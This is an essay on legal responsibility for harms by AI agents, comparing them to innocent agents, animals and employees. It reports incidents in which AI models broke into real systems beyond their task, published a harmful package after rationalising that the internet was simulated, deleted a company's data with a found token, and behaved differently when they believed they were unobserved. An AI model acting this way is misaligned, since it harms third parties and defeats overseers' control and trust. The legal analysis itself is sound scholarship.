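If someone orders an AI agent to steal, the person who gave the order is the thief, and the AI is at most what the law calls an innocent agent. The doctrine of innocent agency helps much less when nobody wanted a crime.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons, and the user only asked for something lawful. The doctrine of innocent agency attributes an intermediary's act to a person who already has a guilty intention, so it does not apply if no human had one.

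Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts treat features of the AI as evidence about the people behind it. An agent's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the care its makers took. Looking at safety design is sensible, since a missing confirmation step is evidence about whoever left it out. It is much more doubtful that courts should infer human intent from an agent's pursuit of goals. The PocketOS agent worked single-mindedly to delete a volume, but it would be wrong to infer that any human intended the deletion.

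People can also be the innocent agents of an AI. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people for physical tasks through online labour platforms. One platform, RentAHuman, already lists jobs such as taking photographs and attending meetings. Suppose a user sets an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent hires a courier who unknowingly carries stolen goods. Krook thinks the courier's liability would depend on what they knew. But if the courier and the user are both innocent and the AI cannot have a guilty mind in law, a prosecutor has nobody to charge with an intentional crime.

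Krook calls this a responsibility gap and proposes new offences based on recklessness and strict liability. The gap is real for crimes that require intention, but it doesn't extend to every other kind of responsibility. A user who gave the agent a credit card and never checked what it was buying may still have been negligent.

### Responsibility for someone else's free act

So far, everyone has agreed that a fully free and informed act normally relieves the earlier actor of responsibility. Blomberg rejects this as a moral claim. He changes the story of Stringer and Omar so that Mouzone really did murder Omar's partner. Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows Omar well enough to put the chance of revenge at 80%. Stringer tells Omar the truth, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable.

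Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success. He argues that Stringer is equally blameworthy in both:

1. People are responsible for what they directly control, such as pulling a trigger or speaking, if they do it freely and understand its moral significance.
2. If they do it in order to bring about a certain result, and the result comes about roughly as they foresaw, they are responsible for the result too.
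3. Stringer meets these conditions whether he uses a gun or a true story.

Omar is also fully to blame, but Blomberg does not think this reduces Stringer's blame. The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Blomberg acknowledges that anyone who thinks we are responsible only for what we directly control will reject the second step.

One objection is that Stringer has much less control over Omar than over a gun. Omar might change his mind if, for example, he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg replies that a plan's fragility does not excuse the person who carries it out. Someone who kills with an absurdly complicated contraption is still a murderer, even if it could have failed at a dozen points, as long as he foresaw how it would work. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who cites an AI agent's unpredictability as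 an excuse, because a plan can be likely to cause harm without being certain to.

Still, Stringer meant Mouzone to die, while developers and deployers rarely intend their agents to do damage. Blomberg thinks his view extends to carelessness, but with less blame. He discusses a doctor who negligently fails to tell a colleague that the usual treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague gives the treatment and a baby suffers. Blomberg thinks the doctor is to blame for both the colleague's action and the harm. If he is right, people who carelessly set a free agent on a harmful course can share the blame for what it does.

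Blomberg leaves open whether the law should follow. There is a decent case that it shouldn't always, because people could hardly sell knives or pass on bad news if they were held responsible for whatever other adults did next.

### A dilemma for the autonomy plea

Saying that the AI acted autonomously therefore may not relieve a person of responsibility. If the AI is not a free agent, its act doesn't break the chain of causes, any more than a dog's bite would. Even if it is a free agent, the person may still be liable for failing to guard against what it did, as the landlord is for the burglar.

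The falling tree shows that a chain can break without a free agent, which weakens the claim about unfree agents. An AI agent might do something freakish enough to count as a coincidence. But the attacker had nothing to do with the tree, whereas a deployer chooses to run the agent and decides what it can access. What the agent does with that access is seldom a coincidence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, also argues against letting developers escape liability because the particular route to the harm was new or obscure.

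An unbroken chain of causes may also lead back to someone who did nothing wrong. If the AI is like a rock, its developer is like the climber, who is liable for the injury only if he was careless, unless strict liability applies. A human's act may still break a chain that runs through an AI. If a deployer understands a safeguard and deliberately turns it off, that might relieve the developer of responsibility, whether the AI is like a rock or counts as an agent.

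If an AI is a free agent, foreseeing its harms may not be enough to make people liable for them. A knife manufacturer foresees stabbings but isn't held liable for them. However, a developer trains the tendencies that lead an agent to act as it does, whereas the manufacturer doesn't make the criminal. Parents also shape their children, and nobody holds them liable for what a 40-year-old son does with a knife. But developers can test a model's behaviour thousands of times before releasing it and withdraw it if it turns out badly, which parents can't do with a son. The developer's role in training is therefore a good reason for liability with current AI agents, although it would be a weaker one if agents ever became as independent as grown-up children.

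Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, raises the further difficulty that AI systems often misbehave in ways humans would not. A landlord knows roughly what burglars do, but experience with human workers may be a poor guide to what an AI agent will do. Rane concludes that the foreseeability of AI harms depends largely on how diligently the creators investigate. That makes this side of the dilemma much stronger against a developer with years of test results than against a small business that has just bought the tool.

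Most accidents with AI agents do not raise this question, because Hart and Honoré's principle requires the later actor to intend the harm. If a human contractor had deleted PocketOS's bookings while trying to fix a login problem, he would have been a free adult, but he would not have intended to destroy the company's records. His mistake would not normally relieve whoever left the token accessible of responsibility. To break the chain as the stranger with the petrol does, an AI would have to understand that it was causing harm and go ahead anyway. Until 2026, there was little evidence about whether AIs do this.

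### The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the internet accessible because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. None of the instructions said which systems the models could attack.

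The models behaved differently when they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library of code, where 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated.
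- An unreleased research model broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test, but stopped after recognising a real company's name.

The remaining incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, came to light later, and Anthropic has studied it less closely.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, mostly treated the models as misled. It stated that they had come to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. On that view, the models were much like the nurse with the laudanum.

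By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. To test Mythos 5, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its steps.

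### Deceived, careless or informed

Whether the models were like deceived adults depends partly on what they would have done if they had known the truth. A nurse who would have given the laudanum anyway is not an innocent agent. Anthropic could investigate this by returning to a point in the record, changing what the model saw, and rerunning it many times.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that the control needed for moral responsibility consists in responding to reasons. They distinguish recognising a reason from acting on it, and Mythos 5 was much better at the first than the second. When researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility in its reasoning rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise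 stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route every time only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model differed somewhat from the nurse, because it had plenty of evidence of the truth and more evidence made little difference. It also differed from the stranger with the petrol, because an unambiguous warning stopped it from attacking the target it knew to be real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. The closest human comparison may be a contractor whose client tells him a building is empty and who carries on with the demolition after hearing voices inside. We would blame him severely, but only because we assume he understands what it means to kill someone.

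The experiments don't establish that Mythos 5 had an understanding of that kind. Researchers also reminded it to stay within the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. An adult who understood why other people's systems were off limits would not need repeated reminders. Mythos 5's behavior looks more like that of a small child, or a dog that obeys only while its owner is watching, although neither could have carried out the attack.

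Opus 4.7 was more like a locksmith who opens a real house because he assumes his customer owns it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that permission affected its behaviour. The research model's decision to stop was less admirable than it looked, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed down within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when its instructions allowed it to give up without a penalty if the test had broken down, it always gave up soon after losing its target. Williams's condition about pressure may therefore matter for AI agents too, since a model whose instructions leave no way to quit is in some respects like an employee who is afraid to report that a job cannot be done.

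These results come from edited records, and Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers. Before treating an AI as equivalent to an informed adult, one would want evidence that it responds to the interests of the people it might harm, and not only to orders. Its responses should also stay much the same when the wording changes, when the task has been running for hours, and when nobody appears to be watching. Mythos 5 did poorly on the last point, acknowledging possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

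None of the possible comparisons would relieve Anthropic or its partner of much responsibility. Neither company knew about the internet connection, so they did not deliberately deceive the models as the mother deceived the nurse. Their position is closer to that of the doctor who failed to pass on a warning. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connection before the tests and monitored the tests as they ran. It also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a commitment to repair but does not admit liability.

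The September findings arguably make Anthropic's position worse. If a human contractor ignores evidence that his client is mistaken, some of the blame moves from the client to him. But Anthropic trained these models, and it had already reported milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in earlier ones. The danger that a model would rationalise continuing an attack is therefore one of the reasons it was careless to leave the connection unchecked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so they could not blame its access on a faulty connection.

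## Owners and the animals they keep

When a dog bites someone, the chain of causation still leads back to its owner, but the owner may argue that they kept the dog carefully and had no reason to expect trouble. Courts heard this defense about animals for centuries before anyone could raise it about software, and they have accepted it for some animals and rejected it for others.

An animal cannot be sued, so courts decide only when its owner has to pay, not how to divide liability between the two. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when something other than a legal person does harm, modern law either traces the harm to a person or treats it as an act of God. AI systems are in the same position, because every jurisdiction that has addressed their status classes them as objects.

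### Bears, camels and cows

Someone who keeps a wild animal has to pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. The third Restatement of Torts, excerpted in the law school handout *Strict Liability*, defines a wild animal as one whose kind has not been generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

The second Restatement of Torts gives the example of a man leading a tame bear along a public road. If the bear mauls a passer-by, the man is liable even if he took every precaution. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on the road, and a careful motorist runs into it in the dark, the man is liable only if he was negligent. Bears are dangerous because they maul people, so strict liability doesn't extend to every accident involving one.

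Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, explains the reasons for this rule. Few people keep bears, so a bear's owner exposes his neighbours to a danger they don't expose him to, for a benefit they don't share. People who do share the benefit have a weaker claim. If an animal escapes from a zoo and injures somebody who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but an injured visitor who came to see the animals has to prove negligence.

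The law is more lenient toward owners of domestic animals. At common law, the owner of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if they knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency. The idea is at least as old as the Book of Exodus, where the owner of an ox that gores someone to death goes unpunished unless the ox had gored before and people had warned him.

*Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) describes an English case of 1940 in which a zoo visitor was feeding apples to a camel when it crushed his hand in its teeth. The court decided that a camel is a domestic animal, because camels work for people all over the world. The zoo did not know of any earlier bite by this camel, so it was not strictly liable. But an owner could acquire such knowledge indirectly. In another case, a nine-year-old girl's knowledge of an animal's bad habits was enough to make her father liable.

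This is sometimes called the one-free-bite rule, a misleading name because an owner can be negligent the first time an animal attacks. In *Draper v Hodder* (1972), seven Jack Russell terriers ran onto a neighbour's property and bit a small child more than 100 times. They had never attacked anyone, and the expert witnesses knew of no similar attack by the breed. The court still found the owner negligent, because he knew that the dogs scavenged as a pack and should have seen that a pack might attack a child. The same reasoning may apply to AI agents that seem harmless individually but work together in large numbers.

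Owners are strictly liable for the damage their livestock do when they stray onto a neighbour's land, even if the animals are gentle and have never strayed before. The American rule covers every kind of animal except dogs and cats. It doesn't apply when a cow wanders onto a road and a car hits it. According to Simons, the Restatement's explanation is that only the cow is active when it tramples a garden, whereas in a road accident the driver is active too. Simons finds this unconvincing, because victims can often take precautions too.

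England used to make the same distinction in an extreme form. Until 1971, a farmer had to pay for crops his cattle ate next door, but owed nothing if the cattle strayed through a broken fence onto a road and caused a bus crash that killed 20 people. Owners now have to take reasonable care to keep their animals off the road.

Some legislatures have also made owners liable even if they didn't know their dog was dangerous. Section 3342 of the California Civil Code makes a dog's owner liable to anyone the dog bites who is in a public place or lawfully on private property, "regardless of the former viciousness of the dog" or what the owner knew about it. About half of American jurisdictions have a similar statute, by Simons's count. California's applies only to bites, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Motor vehicle vs domestic animal* points out, so a driver whose car hits a loose dog can't rely on it.

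### The horses that bolted

England replaced its common-law rules with the Animals Act 1971. The Act makes the keeper of an animal liable, meaning anyone who owns it or has it in their possession, so one animal can have several keepers. For species that are dangerous and not commonly domesticated in Britain, such as tigers, liability is strict. For all other species, the keeper is strictly liable if three conditions are met:

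1. The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. This was due to characteristics that are not normal for the species, or that are normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew about those characteristics.

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, something unknown terrified three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a busy dual carriageway in Devon, where one hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the Henleys had fenced the field properly, and Mirvahedy did not appeal against that finding.

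The dispute was about the second condition. Any horse may bolt if it is frightened enough, so these horses had done nothing abnormal. But horses don't normally bolt except in particular circumstances, such as a panic. The judges decided by three to two that this met the condition, so the Henleys had to pay for an accident they had taken reasonable care to prevent, as Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reported at the time.

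Lord Nicholls saw a case for either answer. People who choose to keep an animal they know is dangerous in some circumstances should arguably bear the risk. But the ordinary risks of common animals are "part of the normal give and take of life". He thought Parliament should choose between these views and judges should interpret what it had written. The decision alarmed horse owners, and insurance premiums rose, according to McNally and Mooney in *Too little, too late*.

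The Henleys' liability under the Act did not depend on their being at fault. The horses' panic was a strong reason not to blame them, but it was no defence to the claim.

### German pets and farm animals

Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper of an animal strictly liable when the animal injures someone or damages property. German courts apply the section to harm that comes from an animal's unpredictable, self-directed behaviour, so the animal's operational autonomy is the reason its keeper is liable.

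In 1908 the legislature added an exception for domestic animals that serve their keeper's occupation or livelihood. A farmer whose cow injures someone can escape liability by proving that he supervised it with proper care or that the injury would have happened anyway, but a pet owner can't. German employers have a similar defense for harm their workers cause.

The exception protected people who couldn't make a living without animals. It would be odd to copy it for AI. A company that runs thousands of agents for profit would get a defence that a pensioner with one AI companion would not, although the company could more easily afford insurance and would be responsible for far more of the risk. Any lesson for AI in the German rule is probably about the burden of proof. A keeper who claims to have taken care has to show what they did, so the victim doesn't have to find out how they ran the farm.

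### Handing over the culprit

Ancient Rome provides the clearest example of the law reducing an owner's liability because another being did the harm. If an ox damaged a neighbour's property, its owner could either pay for the damage or give the neighbour the ox. The same choice applied when a slave stole something or injured someone, and for a long time also when a child did. Lawyers call this noxal surrender.

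If a slave worth 1,000 coins set fire to a barn worth 5,000, the owner could hand over the slave and owe nothing more. The jurist Gaius, writing in the second century AD, explained that it would be unfair for owners and fathers to lose more than the wrongdoer himself through the wickedness of their slaves and children. The owner's loss was limited because he had not committed the crime. If he had known about it and could have prevented it, he lost this protection and had to pay in full.

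Roman lawyers held that slaves could do wrong but that animals could not, because animals lack reason. The limit on the owner's liability was the same for both, so it didn't depend on moral agency. It is therefore a precedent for the claim that operational autonomy alone can reduce someone's liability.

It is also a bad one. The barn's owner, who had nothing to do with the slave, was left 4,000 coins short, while the slave's owner had benefited from the slave's work for years. The limit was unrelated to the harm, since an old ox worth almost nothing can kill as easily as a valuable one. The worst injustice was to the slave, whom the law held capable of committing a crime but also treated as property that could be handed over as compensation. The emperor Justinian abolished the surrender of children in the sixth century but kept it for slaves.

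The rule would work even less well for software. A single copy of an AI agent costs almost nothing to replace, so handing it over would compensate nobody. The underlying model may be worth billions of dollars, so limiting liability to its value would rarely reduce what the owner owed. A company could get much the same protection as a Roman owner by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets, because shareholders normally lose only what they invested. That protection doesn't depend on the agents' autonomy, since it would be the same if the subsidiary ran lorries.

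### Why a surprise excuses some owners and not others

Unpredictability usually makes the law stricter. A bear's owner is liable even for accidents that no precaution would have prevented, because people can't reason with a bear or rely on it to behave tomorrow as it did today. German law applies the same reasoning to pets. But when a tame animal does something for the first time, its owner can escape liability because the behavior was unexpected. In *Whippey v Jones* (2009), a Great Dane bounded up to a runner and knocked him down a slope, breaking his ankle. The court found that the owner had not been negligent, since the dog had never done anything worse to people than bark.

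These results are consistent because each depends on foresight of the kind of act, as with Matthias's robot pet. Everyone knows that bears maul people, and the Henleys knew that frightened horses bolt, but Hector's owner had no such warning about Hector. A good reason to think a tame animal safe excuses its owner. The animal's independence is the same in every case, so it can't explain the different results.

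An owner who argues that an AI agent was autonomous and nobody could have predicted what it would do is therefore giving a reason to class it with wild animals, such as bears. To benefit from the tame-animal rule, the owner would need to show that agents of this kind had a good record in similar conditions.

### Robots as animals

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in *Robots as Animals* (2009) that the law should treat robots like domestic animals. Kelley and colleagues developed the idea in *Liability in Robotics* (2010), which compares the laws of several countries. An owner would normally be liable for failing to take reasonable care, and more strictly liable for a robot known to be dangerous. The approach is attractive because courts already have rules for things that move on their own but are not persons, and those rules distinguish between degrees of danger.

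Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that comparing robots to human beings is a mistake because it tempts people to blame the robot. Medieval European courts put pigs on trial for killing children, which now seems absurd. People have worked with animals for thousands of years and have found many ways to divide the costs of accidents without holding the animals morally responsible.

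The comparison helps separate operational autonomy from moral agency, but it doesn't show which animal an AI agent resembles. A common product with a long record of safe use would resemble a dog. A new model that has internet access and is skilled at breaking into computers seems closer to a bear, even if it behaves better. An animal's category can also change as people gain experience with it, but new models arrive so often that experience with AI agents quickly goes out of date.

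Courts could not apply the animal rules to AI agents without changing them. Both the American definition of a wild animal and the rule on straying livestock are about physical harm, whereas an AI agent is more likely to lose someone's data or money.

### The agent that strayed into a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

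OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. It asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it found that it could run commands on Services Australia's server through the public website, without an account or password. It used this access to read internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

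In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" and that "we did not intend for this activity to occur".

If a farmer's cow had got into a neighbour's garden, neither statement would help the farmer. Mulheron explains that the old English rule on cattle applied only if the animals had strayed. An owner who drove them onto the land committed the separate wrong of trespass. Strict liability for straying therefore exists for visits that nobody authorised or intended. A similar rule for agents would make the developer pay for the damage regardless of what it knew about the model.

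Under the common-law rule for dogs, which required the owner to actually know of the danger, OpenAI might have had a better defence, because its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which made this sort of behaviour notorious, did not happen until July. But the model had failed to get past the controls on one Australian website shortly before it broke into another. Anyone watching would have had a warning, and OpenAI noticed only in August, when it reviewed its old records. The rule was weak here because an owner who never looked at what their animal was doing could truthfully say they did not know it was dangerous. The third Restatement deals with this by including owners who had "reason to know" of the danger.

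An owner's blame for an escaped animal depends on how well it was fenced in. Mulheron contrasts two English cases about cattle on roads. In one, a cow climbed a high gate and then jumped a 12-foot cattle grid, and the judges cleared the farmer because the escape was unforeseeable. In the other, cattle got out through a gate that walkers had left open. The farmer was negligent because he could have kept the gate locked and given walkers another way over the fence at little cost. OpenAI's position looks more like the second farmer's. It gave a route to the live internet to a model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and it has since added network restrictions. The model was clever to find a flaw in the server, but AI developers test their models for the ability to find such flaws.

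The comparison with cattle is limited here because the agent did no physical damage. The harm was mainly the work of investigating the breach and securing the server, plus some loss of public trust. Services Australia had also left a flaw in its website. If the agency was negligent, American law would reduce its compensation by its share of the fault, as it does for someone who carelessly provokes a dangerous dog. That reduction would depend on the agency's own conduct, not on the agent's autonomy.

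Some of what went wrong afterwards had nothing to do with autonomy either. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, yet Gibson's account of OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A farmer who finds his cows on a neighbour's land and waits a month to tell the neighbour is at fault for the delay, however much he owes for the damage they did.

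### One copy and all the others

Labrador owners learn very little about their own dogs when someone else's Labrador bites a child, but if one copy of an AI model breaks into a website, every other copy has the same tendency because it contains the same numbers. A product used by a million customers should therefore get at most one free bite across all of them.

English law would handle this easily. The law firm Thompsons, in *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, reports a Court of Appeal decision that a stable keeper only needed to know that horses in general tend to misbehave in this way at certain times, not that this particular horse had done so before. The Act's second condition also fits AI agents well, because an agent that breaks into systems only when it can't finish its task by legitimate means is like a horse that bolts only when frightened.

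The American rule is more awkward to apply to AI, because it requires a tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. If the category is "copies of this model", a flaw that every copy shares is normal, and the owner is not liable under this rule. A court could avoid this result by comparing the model with AI agents generally. The Restatement's commentary leaves room for flexible categories. Siddoway (2015) notes in *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a case about a ram, that the commentary suggests courts might one day treat particular genders of a species as more dangerous than the rest.

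Even the English Act has a gap for dangers that are always present. Lord Nicholls's example in *Mirvahedy* is a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe because cows are heavy, but they are always heavy, so the second condition may not be met. Much of the danger of AI agents is of this kind, because they always work too fast for anyone to intervene.

Copies of the same AI model can act differently because they receive different instructions and tools, and chance plays a part even when these are the same. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from one point in its record, some copies acted outside the exercise and others didn't. One incident therefore reveals a tendency but not how common it is. Developers also hear about far more incidents than any one customer does, so copying makes it much harder for developers than for customers to claim they didn't know about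 the tendency.

Developers who claimed a fresh start with every new version would deserve one only if they had good evidence that the new training had removed the old tendency. The breeder of a bad-tempered dog could not offer such evidence about its puppies.

### Keepers and breeders

Animal law places responsibility for harm on whoever keeps the animal. A breeder who sells a dog is not its keeper when it bites a stranger five years later. Applied directly to the PocketOS deletion, this rule would place responsibility on PocketOS, which knew less about the model than Anthropic or Anysphere did.

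Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also holds owners responsible, but for a different reason. He argues that in a chain of independent agents, the one receiving a service can always refuse it or find another supplier, so responsibility moves towards the recipient. The company that supplies the language model only offers text, and the agent's owner has the "ultimate responsibility" for what the agent does with that text. The end user is responsible for choosing to use the service.

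This is a fair answer to a user who gives an agent all of an office's passwords, but as a general rule it is too hard on users. The freedom to refuse a service is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it is dangerous, and a small business can't inspect a language model the way a farmer might inspect a horse. Burgess does allow us to ask whether reasonable safeguards existed when somebody programmed the agent, which is a question about the developer's conduct.

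Besides, many AI developers haven't sold their model the way someone sells a dog. They keep it on servers they control, rent out access, and can change or withdraw it at any time. In English law, an animal's keepers include both its owner and anyone who has it in their possession, so on a strict analogy the developer and the customer would both be keepers. In *Flack v Hudson* (2001), a woman who regularly exercised someone else's horse died after it bolted from a tractor. She was a keeper because she had possession of the horse, but the court held that her estate could still sue the owner, who was also a keeper. PocketOS could make a similar argument if the developers knew about a tendency in the model that PocketOS didn't know about.

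A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is much more like a breeder than a keeper, because it can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. OpenAI was both breeder and keeper of the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so it should clearly answer for the break-in.

### Creatures that somebody designed

Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018). They accept that robots and animals have some things in common but argue that the analogy is misleading about both legal liability and moral status. A trainer can influence a dog but has to work with a nature that nobody designed. People make robots, and what a robot does depends on their decisions. Treating it as an animal draws attention away from those decisions.

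The similarity between AI models and bred animals does little to excuse developers, because they have more control over a model than people have over an animal. People designed dogs too, by breeding some to herd sheep and others to guard houses, and developers train models without being able to write or read their behaviour line by line. But nobody could have reliably instructed the Henleys' horses to stop at the road, and a breeder needs years to change a dog's temperament and often fails. A developer can retrain a model within months and prevent it from using a particular tool at all.

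Johnson and Verdicchio are therefore right that animal law is a poor guide to designers' duties. To decide whether a model's design was defective, a court has to ask whether its makers could have made it safer, which no court needs to ask about a horse. The comparison works better for people who did not design the model, such as a business that uses an agent someone else built. That business has much the same duties as someone who takes on a strong dog. It should find out what the agent is known to do, keep it away from things it could damage, and act at the first sign of trouble.

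## Employers, employees and independent contractors

A business that uses someone else's AI agent may prefer to compare it with an employee, since it does an employee's work. The comparison seems at first to help the business, because an employee, unlike a horse, understands what harm is and deserves the blame for any harm he does deliberately. If another being's autonomy ever relieved the person it worked for of responsibility, we would expect it to do so in employment.

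Courts in common-law countries routinely make employers pay for harm their employees cause. This doctrine, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), is the main form of vicarious liability. The injured person has to show that the employee committed a civil wrong, such as negligence, within the scope of the employment. The employer is liable even if it was careful itself. For example, a courier firm that trained a driver well and told him to slow down still has to pay if he carelessly runs someone over while making deliveries.

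### Detours and frolics

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a man crossing Bishopsgate Street in London and broke his leg. The cart's owner argued that his men had no business in that part of the city, and they may have gone there to see a friend. The judge told the jury that a master is liable for a servant who goes out of his way while on the master's business, even against the master's implied orders, but not for a servant who is on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

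Lawyers still argue about where a detour ends and a frolic begins. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a hired mover who stops to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself, and hits someone's car during the stop. Most courts would probably treat such a small deviation as part of the job.

Disobedience alone does not amount to a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road to block a competitor and damaged the other bus. The company had to pay because he was still doing his job, though badly and against orders.

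*Machines Without Principals*, a 2014 article by the law professor David Vladeck, suggests that HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, stopped being anyone's agent when it defied its instructions and went off on its own "frolic and detour". The bus driver's case is a problem for this argument, because he defied his instructions too. HAL also kills the crew because it thinks they endanger the mission, which sounds more like a monstrous way of doing its job than a frolic.

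American courts have sometimes gone further and made employers pay for acts that did not serve the employers' purposes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor returned drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock for repairs. He turned some large wheels on the dock wall as he passed, for unknown reasons, and let water into the dock's tanks. The dock tilted and partly sank, and the ship fell against the dock wall.

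Judge Henry Friendly accepted that the sailor had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard, but still made the government pay because an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". The crew of a docked ship cross the dock at night, and some of them will have been drinking. Friendly thought the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar.

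California's Supreme Court gave a more economic reason in *Hinman v Westinghouse* (1970). A Westinghouse employee had hit a policeman while driving home from a building site. Commuting is normally outside the scope of employment, but Westinghouse paid for its workers' travel, which let it recruit from farther away. The court treated the losses a business is sure to cause as a cost of running it, which the employer can insure against and recover through its prices.

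The same court set a limit in *Lisa M. v Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995). An ultrasound technician had molested a pregnant patient while pretending to examine her. The court held that the hospital was not vicariously liable. The technician's job gave him the opportunity, but that was not enough, because his motives were personal and the assault did not grow out of the work. In an earlier Californian case, a building worker threw a hammer at another firm's employee, and his employer was held liable because the two workers had been quarrelling about the job.

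It is hard to say what would count as a frolic of its own for an AI agent, because an agent has no personal business to pursue. The PocketOS agent looked for a token to get past a login problem, so its search was at most a detour. Friendly's test is probably easier to apply to software, because it doesn't require working out the agent's motives. If agents that get stuck are known to try any password they can find, then damage done with a found password is characteristic of using them. A failure unlike any seen before might fall outside the test.

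### The employee's own debt

An employee remains liable even when the employer pays. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI and the law of agency, notes that people who act for others are personally liable for their own negligence or fraud, even when they act within their authority. The victim can claim the whole amount from either the employee or the employer but can collect it only once. Most victims pursue the employer, who has more money.

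So an employee's moral agency gives the victim a second person to sue without reducing what the employer owes. But if the courier firm did everything it reasonably could, the driver deserves the blame for the accident and the firm deserves none, even though it has to pay. The doctrine is therefore a reason to reject an agent's autonomy as grounds for reducing liability, but not a reason to criticize a deployer who was careful.

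### Careful employers in Germany

German law makes it easier for employers to avoid liability. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, someone who uses another person to carry out a task is liable for damage that person unlawfully does to others while doing it. But the employer is not liable if they prove that they took reasonable care in choosing the worker and, where the job called for it, in supervising and equipping them. Employers can also avoid liability by proving that the damage would have happened even with such care.

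A rule that excuses careful employers would, if applied to AI agents, reward a company for testing a model before using it, restricting its access and reading its logs. It would also leave people harmed by a well-run company without compensation. German courts dislike leaving victims uncompensated and have found ways around the rule. They often let victims sue in contract, where a business is liable for the people it uses to perform its obligations, even if it chose them carefully. They also expect companies to organise their work to prevent harm, and treat a failure to do so as the company's own fault.

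Section 831 would suit software better than the common-law rule in one respect, because it requires the worker's act to be unlawful but does not require the worker to be at fault. A court would therefore not have to decide whether a program can be negligent. It would still have to extend the section by analogy, since the text is about using another person. Even then, the worker's independence does not in itself excuse the employer, who may need to take more care in choosing a worker who makes more decisions alone.

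### Work that someone else controls

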